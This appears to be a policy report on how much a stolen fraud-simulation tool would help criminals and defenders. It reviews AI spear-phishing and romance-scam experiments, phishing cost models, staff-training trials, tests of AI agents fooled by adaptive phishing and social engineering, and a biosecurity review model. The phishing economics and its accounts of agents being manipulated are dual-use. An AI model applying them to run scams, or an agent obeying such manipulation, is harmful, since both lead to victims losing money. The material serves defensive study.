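Uplift = N(p₁ − p₀)v + N(c₀ − c₁) + (F₀ − F₁)

The first part comes from better persuasion, the second from cheaper attempts and the third from a cheaper start.

How much a simulator would help a fraudster depends as much on what they would otherwise use as on the quality of the simulator. AI-written emails compare very well with ordinary spam and less well with emails written by a skilled person, and a gang that already uses a chatbot may gain almost nothing from a second one. Most published experiments compare AI with spam or with people, so their results probably overstate what a stolen simulator would add for a criminal who already uses AI.

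### The spear-phishing trial

Heiding and colleagues measured click rates and costs in a trial that split 101 volunteers at random into four groups. One group received a lightly adapted spam email about a research workshop, and 12% clicked its link. The click rate was 54% for an email the researchers wrote using studies of persuasion, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked first.

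When the researchers checked those emails, they changed the text in 48% of them, usually by a word or two, and corrected the profile in 8%. The corrections took 2 minutes 41 seconds per message on average, while researching and writing a comparable email by hand took about 34 minutes.

Each group had only 24 to 26 people, so one click changed a group's rate by about four percentage points, and the true rate for any of the three better groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The trial is good evidence that a tailored email beats spam, but weak evidence that AI-written emails work as well as a human expert's. A formatting mistake makes the comparison less reliable still. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended over a whole block of text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the correct version. The volunteers also came from universities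 and had agreed to receive emails, and those in the expert group were offered research work that suited them. The AI writer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from 2024.

The same team tested AI as a filter, which matters here because a blocked email lowers p. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious each of 381 emails was. It flagged 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. It caught every phishing email written by AI or by an expert, and the ten it missed were all everyday phishing emails. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails that volunteers had received.

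Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that the filter raises no false alarms. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of normal mail, which no office would tolerate, would still get through 18 emails without an error about one time in twenty. The team's own tool generated 301 of the phishing emails, so the test covered one style of attack much better than others. If the result holds more widely, such a filter would eliminate most of the attacker's p for $3 to $9 per thousand emails, but only at organisations that used it.

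### Cost, not persuasion

To estimate how much money a fraudster makes from clicks, Heiding and colleagues needed to know how often a click leads to a loss. They found no credible figures for fraud, so they used conversion rates from marketing of 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9%. They assumed that a fraudster takes $136 from the average victim, and valued the fraudster's time at either the average US wage of $34.55 an hour or a global average of $2.25. Each email cost one cent to send, plus four cents for the AI model if they used one.

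The table applies the formula to these figures, using the middle conversion rate and the global wage. Here p is the click rate multiplied by 2.35%. Each figure is rounded separately.

| | Ordinary phishing | Human expert | AI | AI with human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 11.5% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Working time per target | 15 min | 30 min | 1 min | 4 min 24 s |
| Expected take per target (pv) | $0.37 | $1.73 | $1.72 | $1.79 |
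| Cost per target (c) | $0.57 | $1.14 | $0.09 | $0.22 |
| Profit per target before set-up | −$0.20 | $0.60 | $1.63 | $1.57 |

The AI tool earns $1.03 more per target than the human expert, and on these figures the whole gain comes from its lower cost. Cheaper attempts add $1.05 per target, and the slightly lower click rate subtracts about a cent.

The tool also has to earn back its development cost. Heiding and colleagues priced their 260 hours of work at $62 an hour, which makes F $16,120. At $1.03 a target, AI becomes more profitable than hand-written emails after about 15,600 targets. They put the crossover at around 5,000 whatever the conversion rate, but that number does not follow from the costs in their table. The table does support their other break-even point, 9,878 targets, where the AI tool first makes a profit.

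With 100,000 targets, a fraudster would earn about $59,700 from handwritten emails and about $147,100 from the AI tool after its development costs, an uplift of $87,400. Writing the emails by hand would also take 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working full time for a year. With 1,000 targets, the fraudster would lose more than $14,000 using the AI tool and would do better to write the emails by hand.

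The paper's best-known claim is that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable in large campaigns, but no single comparison in the table gives that figure. Profit per hour of work at the global wage is about 82 times higher with AI than with a human expert at the middle conversion rate, and about 36 times higher at the top rate. These ratios matter to a fraudster who is short of time and has an endless supply of people to email. For a fixed list of targets, such as the 300 employees of one company, total profit is only 2.7 times higher with AI, before development costs.

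Three assumptions behind the cost figures are questionable. The model assumes the human expert spends 30 minutes on each target, but in the trial every person in that group received essentially the same email. Spread over the group, that half hour costs about six cents per recipient, compared with nine cents for the AI tool. The researchers reply that one email would not suit a larger and more varied list. That is probably right, but then the email's 54% click rate would not apply to that list either.

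The second problem is that the model assumes a wage of $62 an hour for the tool's developer but $2.25 for the fraudster. A developer who earned the lower wage could build the tool for $585, and it would overtake writing by hand after about 570 targets. The real fixed cost for a gang in a poor country is probably between $585 and the model's figure, and closer to $585 if the gang can use AI to write the code.

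Finally, the conclusion that cost matters most depends on the $136 figure. Heiding and colleagues accept that a targeted corporate fraud may bring in more than $10,000. At that amount, one extra percentage point in the click rate is worth $2.35 per target, more than twice what automation saves, so a criminal targeting a finance director would willingly pay for the half hour.

### A field test with 7,700 recipients

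At larger scale, AI has looked less like an expert. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test emails to 7,741 people at a university as part of its phishing-awareness training. Starting with only an email address, their software searched the web, read the top five results, summarised what it found about the person and wrote a personalised email. It used freely available models running on the researchers' own computers.

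Generic phishing emails drew clicks from 3.9% of recipients, with little difference between those written by a person and those written by a model. AI-tailored emails drew clicks from 10.0%, and hand-tailored emails from 24.2%. The AI emails cost about three cents each.

Real people clicked these links in their own inboxes, so the test is much closer to an actual attack than a survey, and it is far larger than the Heiding trial. But it covers only one university and counts only clicks. The researchers describe their set-up as a lower bound, because they used no commercial models and did little to refine the instructions. That may explain part of the gap between the two studies, since the Heiding tool ran on stronger models and started from the volunteers' own answers. The human-written emails also differed. Czybik and colleagues had people write to individuals, whereas the Heiding team's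 expert email went to a whole group.

An earlier university experiment, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), found AI-written emails about as effective as human-written ones. It imitated messages from a colleague's hijacked account and used fixed texts for each topic, so it tested writing without research on individual recipients. AI seems to match people at writing generic phishing emails, but the evidence that it matches them at tailored ones comes largely from the Heiding trial.

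The field results make the uplift much smaller. With the same $136 haul, the middle conversion rate, one cent for sending and one minute of labour for the AI version, an AI-tailored email earns about 24 cents per target. A generic email sent in bulk for a cent earns 11 cents. A person who spends half an hour on each target loses 36 cents per target, despite the much higher click rate. AI is the most profitable of the three, but it earns only about 13 cents more per target than bulk phishing, so it would need more than 126,000 targets to repay $16,120 of development.

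### What personal details add

Personalisation accounts for most of the gain over bulk email, and two more studies from 2026 tried to find out how it works. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States for their job details, the name of a colleague and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote each person up to eight phishing emails at four levels of detail, from the employer's name alone to the colleague and the project.

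People said they would open the link in 31.9% of answers at the lowest level and 43.0% at the highest. The two middle levels, at about 36%, were not clearly different from the lowest. Among people who would not click, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28%. This also helps an attacker, because security teams learn from reports that a campaign has started.

Incorrect details made the emails less convincing. One participant grew suspicious because an email mentioned lesson plans they never wrote, another because their employer had no events team. The survey is limited because everyone knew the emails were fake and nobody could click anything. The participants also supplied the most useful facts themselves. An outside fraudster would have to find out which colleague shares which project with the target, and sometimes could not.

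Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, took the details from Instagram instead. They collected public posts from 200 users and had five models write nearly 18,000 emails based on those posts. Ten to 15 posts per person gave the models most of the details they could use. Seventy paid raters then judged a sample alongside real phishing emails. On a five-point scale of suspicion, the AI emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. The raters found the AI emails slightly less suspicious than even the ordinary business emails in the test.

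The result is less alarming than it looks. The real emails came from a database of reported phishing, so somebody had already recognised them as fraudulent, and the researchers picked the AI samples as representative examples. More importantly, no rater was the target of the email they were judging. The AI emails contained between 17 and 50 names of people, places and organisations, most of them invented, and only one or two facts taken from the person's posts. The intended recipient can often spot invented details that a stranger can't, and Francia and colleagues found that such mistakes reveal that an email is fake. The raters' scores therefore measure how plausible the writing is and provide little evidence about p. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, are also old, and newer ones may invent less.

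### A week of conversation

The best evidence that AI can persuade better than people comes from romance scams, in which a fraudster spends weeks befriending someone online before steering them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., December 2025) reports an experiment on the befriending stage. Twenty-two volunteers chatted by text for a week with two partners, believing both were human. One was a person, and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed a seven-day plan adapted from real scammers' manuals.

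On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI partner got 46% of volunteers to install it, and the human partner got 18%. Volunteers also rated the AI partner higher on overall trust and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. Several had briefly suspected that they were talking to a machine but dismissed the idea. When the researchers revealed that one of the partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified the right one.

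In a group of 22, the difference between 46% and 18% is six people. Some of that gap may come from the apps, since the AI recommended a productivity tool and the human partners recommended a puzzle game. The apps were free, so participants lost nothing by installing them. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that experienced scammers would probably do better. The participants came mainly from university circles, and the researchers had asked them to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying.

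Even with those limits, the experiment suggests that persuasion could matter more than cost in long conversations. A tireless, attentive AI would have hundreds of chances to persuade the victim, compared with one in an email, and it would be competing with a human worker who is handling dozens of other chats. In the formula, p₁ could therefore exceed p₀, and v is large because victims of these scams often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

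### What criminals already use

A fraudster may be able to get all of this without stealing a simulator. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations in South-East Asia, most of them trafficking survivors. From late 2024 they asked about AI, and all 34 people interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to improve the tone of messages, translate them, or draft replies from the chat so far. Face-swapping software for short video calls was also routine. Managers had begun to share collections of useful prompts, and a few operations were testing whether one worker could run several AI-assisted chats at once.

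Fraudsters can buy what a chatbot can't supply. One survivor told the researchers that a ready-made copy of a fake investment website, with its source code, cost a little over $200. Three companies' commercial safety filters correctly recognised none of the 250 AI-written romance-scam dialogues the team tested, although the best of the three caught 97.6% of tax scams. The first weeks of a romance scam consist of friendly conversation, without the threats and demands that a tax scam contains.

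These interviews describe one region and one type of fraud, and people who have escaped from a compound are not a random sample of fraudsters. Broader figures exist but are hard to interpret. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of research on AI-written phishing, cite an industry estimate that 82.6% of phishing emails show signs of AI use, and reported losses of $10.3 million in 2025 from phishing that involved language models. If the estimate is even roughly correct, the reported losses are tiny, probably because victims seldom know whether AI wrote the email. The review also repeats an industry claim that 54% of recipients click on AI phishing, against 12% for traditional campaigns. Those percentages match the Heiding trial's, so the claim is probably based on that trial.

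The most recent official account concerns hacking more than fraud. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers who pair automated attack frameworks with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers of commercial ones. The frameworks began as red-team tools. The agency identified one called Artex as the main one in use, and it was reportedly used in a compromise at the European Commission. The 2025 reports about Villager and HexStrike AI had named no victims, but by late 2026 organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents to the agency.

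The NCSC added that the weaknesses these attackers exploit are not new and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. This fits the objection that general models and existing tools already supply everything. But the agency also found that the frameworks made attacks faster, more persistent, cheaper and larger in scale. Its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), likewise expects AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks much more than their goals. In the formula, these are changes to c and N, and they can produce a large uplift even if p doesn't change. Reviewers who checked only whether a simulator lets criminals do something they couldn't do before would miss most of the harm.

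The NCSC's account also weakens the objection because attackers still wanted a red-team framework to put around the open models, which were available to everyone.

### What a simulator could still add

The value of a stolen copy depends heavily on who takes it. Suppose the thief pays nothing for the tool and emails 100,000 people, earning about $163,000 at the Heiding trial's rates. A gang that could have built the same tool saves only the $16,120 development cost. Someone who can't program would otherwise have sent everyone the same spam email and earned about $36,000, so they gain roughly $127,000. That gain drops to about $13,000 with the click rates from the field test by Czybik and colleagues.

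Both calculations assume that the thief can collect the money. At the Heiding rates, a campaign of that size would need to take money from more than 1,200 victims, and the model leaves out the time this takes. In the scam compounds, 87% of staff do the chatting, and senior specialists take over to extract the money. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this stage was too important to hand to a machine. A gang with enough targets but too few specialists would gain little from a tool that brought in more conversations.

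General models lack the software that joins research, writing, sending and follow-up into one process. The scam workers in the interviews copied and pasted by hand. To run a convincing week-long chat, the researchers had to build an agent with separate components for remembering earlier days, pacing its replies and restarting a conversation that had lapsed. Heiding and colleagues likewise say that downloading an open model and prompting it does not create a system that can phish by email at scale. A conversational simulator built for testing staff already contains most of this software.

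Integration would not make every gang switch. Insiders said cost remained the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked workers were cheaper than access to a model. For those gangs c₁ is higher than c₀, the reverse of the email case, and the AI's apparent advantage in winning trust would have to make up the difference. A hijacked account at a simulation vendor would remove the cost barrier for as long as the gang had access, because the vendor or its customer would be paying for the model.

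A simulator may also hold a record of how real employees responded to thousands of different lures, which no general model has. If a fraudster could use that record to raise the click rate of AI emails from the field test's 10.0% to the 24.2% achieved by emails that people wrote, each target would be worth about 45 cents more, or $45,000 over 100,000 targets. That is nearly three times the cost of building the tool. Nobody has shown that outcome data can do this, and much of what a fraudster would learn from it, such as the value of naming a colleague, is now in published papers. A customer's staff records would be more directly useful, because they could supply the colleague and project details that an outsider struggles to find, without the errors that make people suspicious.

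The benefit of reliability to a fraudster is harder to estimate. The Heiding tool profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases, and 71% of its emails needed no changes, compared with 25% of AI emails in the team's 2023 study. A commercial vendor has reason to fix the remaining failures because its customers complain about them, and a criminal using the tool would benefit from those fixes. Errors may matter less in chat, though. The agent that Gressel and colleagues built sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, but apologizing for being forgetful was enough to keep the conversation going.

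The researchers evidently think the assembled system is worth protecting. Gressel's and Heiding's teams declined to publish their code, and the code archive for *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* is open only to official security institutions and academic collaborators, after an ethical review and under a confidentiality agreement. Their caution reflects a judgement about uplift, but none of them measured it. All the trials so far have compared AI with spam or with people, and by the end of 2026 a fraudster is unlikely to be choosing between those. Measuring uplift would take an experiment that gave one group of novices a simulator and another an ordinary chatbot subscription, with the same time and the same consenting targets.

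## What defenders gain from simulated fraud

A reviewer would have to weigh how much a tool helps fraudsters against how much it helps defenders. Organisations use simulated fraud to train staff, to check whether payment rules hold under pressure, and to build detection software and AI agents that resist manipulation. The evidence that simulated fraud helps is weak for staff training, the most common of these uses, and stronger for training AI agents, one of the newest.

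### Field trials of staff training

Most simulated phishing is part of embedded training, in which an employee who clicks the link in a test email lands on a page explaining the mistake. Many employers also require a yearly security course. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) examined both at UC San Diego Health, where 19,789 employees received one test email a month for eight months.

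The health system randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. In four groups, people who clicked saw a training page that was either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for. In the fifth, a control group, people who clicked saw an error message that did not mention phishing.

Trained staff clicked on the test emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. With each of the ten emails weighted equally, about 13.8% of untrained staff clicked and 12.0% of trained staff. The choice of email mattered far more. An email about an Outlook password got clicks from 1.8% of recipients, and one about vacation policy got clicks from 30.8%.

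Cutting clicks by an eighth barely helps against an attacker who needs only one. If a fraudster emails 20 employees and each decides independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95% without the training and 92% with it. The training helps more against frauds in which each victim loses money separately, because fewer clicks could reduce the amount stolen by up to an eighth.

Part of the explanation is that embedded training reaches few people at a time. In a typical month only about 10% of staff clicked, so the other 90% got no training from the test, although 56% clicked at least once over the eight months. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and staff completed the training in only 24% of visits. People who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who left one unfinished, but conscientious employees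 may be more likely both to finish lessons and to avoid links.

Staff who had just taken the yearly course, which used material from KnowBe4, clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, since a course with a small but lasting effect would produce the same pattern. Ho and colleagues expected any effect to fade, because in earlier studies people's scores on security quizzes fell back within months.

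Two other large randomised trials were no more encouraging. *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) compared two kinds of course at a US financial technology firm, and *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain and colleagues, 2021) tested embedded training at a large company.

| Trial | Staff | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | 8 months, one email a month | Four kinds of training page against an error page | Trained staff clicked 1.7 points less often |
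| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | One email, up to three months after training | Video lectures, with or without exercises, against no training | No significant difference: 10.5% of trained staff clicked, 9.8% of untrained |
| Lain and colleagues | About 14,000 | 15 months, eight emails | Embedded training against none | Trained staff clicked more often |

The title of the Rozema and Davis paper overstates its evidence. Regulations required the firm to train nearly everyone, which left only 462 people in the control group. With so few people, the training could have lowered the click rate by as much as about two percentage points or raised it by as much as three and a half, a range that includes the small benefit found in San Diego.

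A smaller study by Lain's team, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), did find that embedded training slightly reduced later clicks. But according to Ho and colleagues' summary, staff who received only a warning about the consequences of failing again did just as well. The benefit may come from the reminder that phishing exists, which doesn't require a convincing simulation.

Most earlier studies were more favourable, but many tested volunteers in laboratories or had no untrained group, and some were short. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists a South African experiment that covered all 25,579 email users at one institution but lasted two weeks, and another that tested 355 university members ten days after training. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is longer, covering 12 months and more than 13,000 emails, starting with a round before any training. However, everyone who failed a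 test received a follow-up lesson, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and a change in clicks might come from a change in the emails. *Different Seas, Different Phishes* (Braun, Hörnemann et al., 2025) found large differences between industries and between scenarios, which makes a single company's click rate hard to interpret.

The San Diego trial tested training similar to what companies buy, with monthly simulations and training pages from Proofpoint, a major vendor. But Ho and colleagues measured only clicks, and simulations might still encourage staff to report suspicious emails. Rozema and Davis measured reporting and found no significant difference between trained staff (9.7%) and untrained staff (8.9%).

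### Whether more realism would help

An article in ITSECBUZZ Magazine (2025) claims that realistic simulations bring "higher awareness, better reporting rates, and measurable risk reduction". Research on realism has instead measured how many people fall for the message. Czybik and colleagues showed that tailoring raises the click rate. *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-written emails in a study covering 36,699 people in organisations of different sizes, and click rates passed 30% in places, particularly in smaller companies. Neither result shows that employees become harder to fool after seeing more realistic simulations.

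More realistic emails could help indirectly by sending more people to the training page. The AI-tailored emails in the Czybik test drew about two and a half times as many clicks as the generic ones, so a training page behind them would have reached more people. But reaching more people helps little if most of them close the page within seconds. Employers can also get clicks without AI. The vacation email in San Diego fooled a larger share of recipients than the hand-tailored emails in the Czybik test, though the two workplaces may differ in other ways.

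Rozema and Davis found one hint in favour of difficult simulations. Trained staff clicked on the hardest emails about five points less often than untrained staff, but on easier emails four to seven points more often. The researchers treat this pattern as insignificant, although its p-value of 0.014 would normally count as significant. The comparison splits the 462 untrained people across three difficulty levels, so the result justifies another trial but is too weak to rely on.

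Tailoring the lesson rather than the lure has not helped much either. In San Diego, pages about the exact email an employee had clicked did not consistently work better than generic pages. *Improving Phishing Resilience with AI-Generated Training* (Greco, Desolda and colleagues, 2025) reports two controlled studies with 480 people in which test scores were higher after AI-written lessons than before them. Matching the lessons to each person's psychological profile made no measurable difference, and longer lessons helped slightly more. A language model can therefore save an employer the work of writing lessons without imitating a fraudster.

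None of these trials used phone calls, so they can't show whether a cloned voice teaches better than a generic one. A suitable experiment would assign staff at random to realistic simulations, plain simulations or none, then send everyone the same new attack some months later. Large vendors have enough customers to run it. Townsend (2026), in *Social Engineering Detection Moves Into the Live Conversation*, reports that the lack of evidence for awareness training is driving some companies towards tools that detect deepfakes during a call.

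### Testing procedures

Simulation may be more useful for testing an organisation's rules than for teaching its staff. A callback rule requires an employee asked for money or access to hang up and call the person back on a number already on file. Two-person approval requires a second employee to authorise a payment. Both rules exist for cases where someone has already believed the fraudster, so a click rate, which records that first mistake, is a poor measure of how well they work.

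The share of staff who would lose the company money is roughly:

Share who pay = share deceived × share of those who then skip the rule

Suppose a caller deceives 20% of staff and 10% of those people skip the callback. Then 2% of staff pay. Training that cut deception by an eighth, as in San Diego, would reduce that to 1.75%. Halving the share who skip the callback would reduce it to 1%. An employer who knows only the click rate can't tell whether to focus on reducing deception or skipped callbacks.

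A simulated call can show where the procedure fails. The employee may agree to call back but use a number the caller supplied. The number on file may be out of date. A second approver may sign because a trusted colleague already has, and a manager who complains about callbacks may have taught the team to skip them. An employer can fix these problems without making anyone better at spotting lies.

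The large trials tested emails, so they don't directly measure how often people follow such rules. The nearest measurements come from AI agents. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated world of more than 30 applications, in which an AI attacker poses as a relative, colleague or company and asks a user's agent for money or secrets. The paper scores whether the agent checked the attacker's claims separately from whether it lost anything. Without special training or safety instructions, every model checked fewer than a third of the claims it could have checked. Attacks succeeded much more often when the agent had no working way to check. At the hardest level, the attacker's accomplices answered the agent's calls and confirmed the false story, which sometimes made the agent more confident in it.

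People may behave differently in a simulation, but an employer can still test for the same weakness. A callback fails if the fraudster controls the other end of the line. In the Hong Kong case, a second approver who had joined the deepfake meeting would have seen the same fake colleagues as the first.

This kind of test needs a caller who can press an employee to make an exception, which a fixed recording can't do. It doesn't need a cloned voice, because a callback rule should hold even when the caller really is the finance director. The director can make the test call, which is fully realistic and creates no voice clone that could be stolen. For a finance team of a dozen people, human testers would work as well as an AI caller. The AI becomes useful when an organisation wants to call thousands of employees or repeat the test often.

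Simulated emails can also test how quickly an organisation notices a campaign. Lain and colleagues found that employee reports could work as a detection system without creating much extra work for the security team. At the 9.6% reporting rate Rozema and Davis measured, an email to 1,000 people would produce about 96 reports. The employer also needs to know how soon the first report arrives and how long the security team takes to remove the email from other inboxes, and a plain phishing template is enough to measure both.

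### Training detectors and AI agents

Detection software needs examples of the attacks it will face, and old examples become less useful as criminals adopt AI. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) reports that existing detectors performed worse on emails reworded by a language model and improved when such emails were added to their training data. The benefit may be smaller now, since the filter test by Heiding and colleagues suggested that general models are good detectors without special training.

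AI agents that read email need a harder test, because they can act on a message as well as judge it. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) first gave six agents phishing emails from public collections. The agents caught all of them and obeyed none. The researchers then had other models write new emails, using each agent's responses to improve the next batch. Four of the agents did much worse, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed little. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus rose from 0.12 on unadapted synthetic emails to 0.95 on the adapted ones, on a combined 0-to-1 susceptibility scale.

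The researchers also wrote one general recipe and tried it on nine further agents. Four of these caught fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%. When a version of the recipe used obvious pressure, relying on authority and urgency, both agents tested caught every email. Many of the rates are apparently based on only about a dozen emails. The researchers also scored the agents' chosen actions and draft replies without carrying them out. The experiment still gives a good reason not to certify an agent on old phishing emails alone.

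In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can protect someone from fraud during a conversation. They wrote 300 fictional exchanges between a renter and someone offering housing, 240 of them fraudulent, and showed them to five models a few messages at a time. At each step the model could let the conversation continue, ask for verification, warn the renter or stop, and it had to identify what was wrong.

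Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 96.3% of the frauds and in 1.7% of the honest conversations. Qwen2.5-7B never intervened. Llama 3.1 8B intervened in 24.2% of the frauds and 31.7% of the honest conversations, so its warnings were misleading. Intervening was easier than finding the cause. Claude gave the right reason at its first intervention in 195 of 231 cases, but in only 16 of the 60 cases where the contact had no control over the property on offer. The reason matters because the renter uses it to decide what to check. If a real agent's listing leads to an unauthorised payment page, a warning that the agent might be an impostor could lead the renter to confirm the agent's identity and then pay the wrong account.

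These two papers measured defences, while He, Han and colleagues used their simulated world to improve one. An attacker model invented frauds, kept notes on what worked and tried again. A small defender model, Qwen3-8B, was trained with rewards for checking claims and penalties for dangerous actions such as transferring money. On the Chinese test set, the share of successful attacks fell from 84.3% to 38.8%, and the average loss per task fell from ¥3,536 to ¥562. The trained defender still completed 87.5% of legitimate requests and wrongly refused 5% of them, whereas GPT-5.4, which resisted attacks better, wrongly refused 45%.

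This is the clearest measured benefit of simulated fraud in the field, though 38.8% is still a high failure rate for software that handles money. More training did not always help. In a smaller test, the defender did best after five rounds of training, when 40.0% of attacks succeeded. After seven rounds, 45.0% succeeded.

### Fictional targets and weaker generators

All three agent benchmarks used invented people, accounts and companies, and none of the researchers sent a message to a real inbox. Invented targets are therefore enough to compare and train agents, if they are detailed. The user in the SEA world has relatives, medical records, bank balances and past purchases, so an agent can check a story against these facts. Creating such a user takes work, but researchers don't have to profile or deceive a real person, and they don't need sending accounts or cloned voices that a thief could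 use against the public.

A weaker generator is a worse substitute. When He, Han and colleagues trained the defender against a smaller attacker model, 52.5% of later attacks succeeded, compared with 40.0% after training against the stronger one. Every success rate in that test is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests it used 40 tasks, so the gap may be only five tasks. Their comparison of test frauds is more convincing. Frauds that people designed with help from anti-fraud specialists succeeded against the untrained Qwen model 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best set that an AI designed unaided. The AI's frauds asked for implausible sums too soon or mentioned facts that did not fit the user. Testing an agent only on those would have made it look much safer than it was.

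Whether the simulated attacker has to adapt depends on the purpose of the simulation. Xu and colleagues froze their conversations so that every model saw the same evidence. This was enough to separate good defenders from bad ones, but it could not show what would happen if the fraudster responded to a warning. Studying that, or finding the failures that Tan, Li and Zhao exposed, requires a generator that learns from the defender. This produces a record of what works against a particular agent, which could help a thief attack the same agent in use, though nobody has tested whether it would help against people.

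It is also unclear how much of the protection would remain outside the simulation. The SEA applications lack multi-factor authentication and delayed payments, and the attacks are text only. A bank would need to test a trained agent on its own systems, using fictional customers and its real payment controls, before relying on it.

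## Review before the work begins: the biosecurity model

Biologists have long had to weigh an experiment's protective value against its possible misuse, because work that helps to design a vaccine can also reveal how to make a disease more dangerous. The United States has rewritten its rules on such experiments several times in the past two decades. The latest version, from July 2026, requires review before the government funds the work, which makes it a useful model for reviewing a fraud simulator before anyone builds it.

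### From the Fink report to the 2025 executive order

In 2002 scientists assembled poliovirus from chemicals. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) treats this as proof that gene synthesis is dual-use. Two years later a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published a plan for reviewing dual-use research. The Fink report named seven kinds of experiment that deserved closer review, such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a pathogen spread. It proposed that universities' existing safety committees review them first, and the government soon created a national advisory board on biosecurity.

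That board faced its hardest case in 2011, after two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. The board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Other scientists objected that health laboratories needed those details to recognise dangerous mutations in viruses from wild birds. The board changed its mind in spring 2012, after the teams revised their papers, and both appeared in full that year. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that flu researchers had meanwhile voluntarily stopped such experiments and resumed them only in early 2013.

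The viruses already existed when the board reviewed the research, so it could only argue over the wording of two articles. A university faces the same problem if it first reviews a fraud simulator when the makers submit a paper.

In March 2012, while the dispute continued, the government told its agencies to check the research they funded on 15 listed pathogens and toxins for seven worrying effects. A 2014 policy made universities responsible for some of the checking. Guidance issued in 2017 added a pre-funding review of projects likely to create a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. These rules depended on federal funding. When a Boston University study of a modified coronavirus caused alarm in 2022, university officials said it fell outside the rules because it had no federal funding, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen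 research*.

A 2024 policy widened the set of experiments that needed special review, though less than an earlier proposal would have (*Science* article in University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

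The earlier policy barely took effect. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ended federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new and more harmful properties. The order paused projects that might qualify and called for a new policy. Several experts found its wording vague and too broad. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health described Lipsitch's support for the order as cautious.

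### How the July 2026 policy works

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans some research and sends uncertain cases to review. Suppose a university laboratory wants federal money to find out which mutations let a flu virus resist a common drug.

The lead researcher must first compare the plan with a definition that has two parts. One part is a list of seven outcomes:

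- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, or easier to transmit or disperse
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
- creating or rebuilding an eradicated or extinct agent

The flu project clearly involves the third of these. The other part of the definition covers work that could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or heavy trade losses in farming. If the project meets both parts and aims at the outcome, achieves it or runs a "substantial risk" of achieving it, the government will not fund it. If the project only has the potential to achieve the outcome, the government may fund it after a review. "Potential" means that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial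 likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but very improbable.

The researcher declares the answer in writing. An official at the university certifies the application, and both face legal penalties for false statements. If the answer is "possibly", the researcher and an institutional panel write a first analysis of risks and benefits before applying. The panel needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.

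An application that the funding agency takes seriously then needs a full risk-benefit assessment and a mitigation plan. The plan explains how the laboratory will change the experiment so that it does not produce the banned result. The flu laboratory, for instance, might propose to study resistance in a weakened strain that cannot spread. The plan also includes safeguards such as computer security, restricted access to materials and advance notice to journals. The government explicitly does not allow a plan for doing the dangerous version safely.

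The file then goes to a single independent federal body, whose members come from fields including microbiology, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable. Emergencies and national security projects can get a faster review, within 30 days. The funding agency still makes the decision, but the body reports publicly on its recommendations each year.

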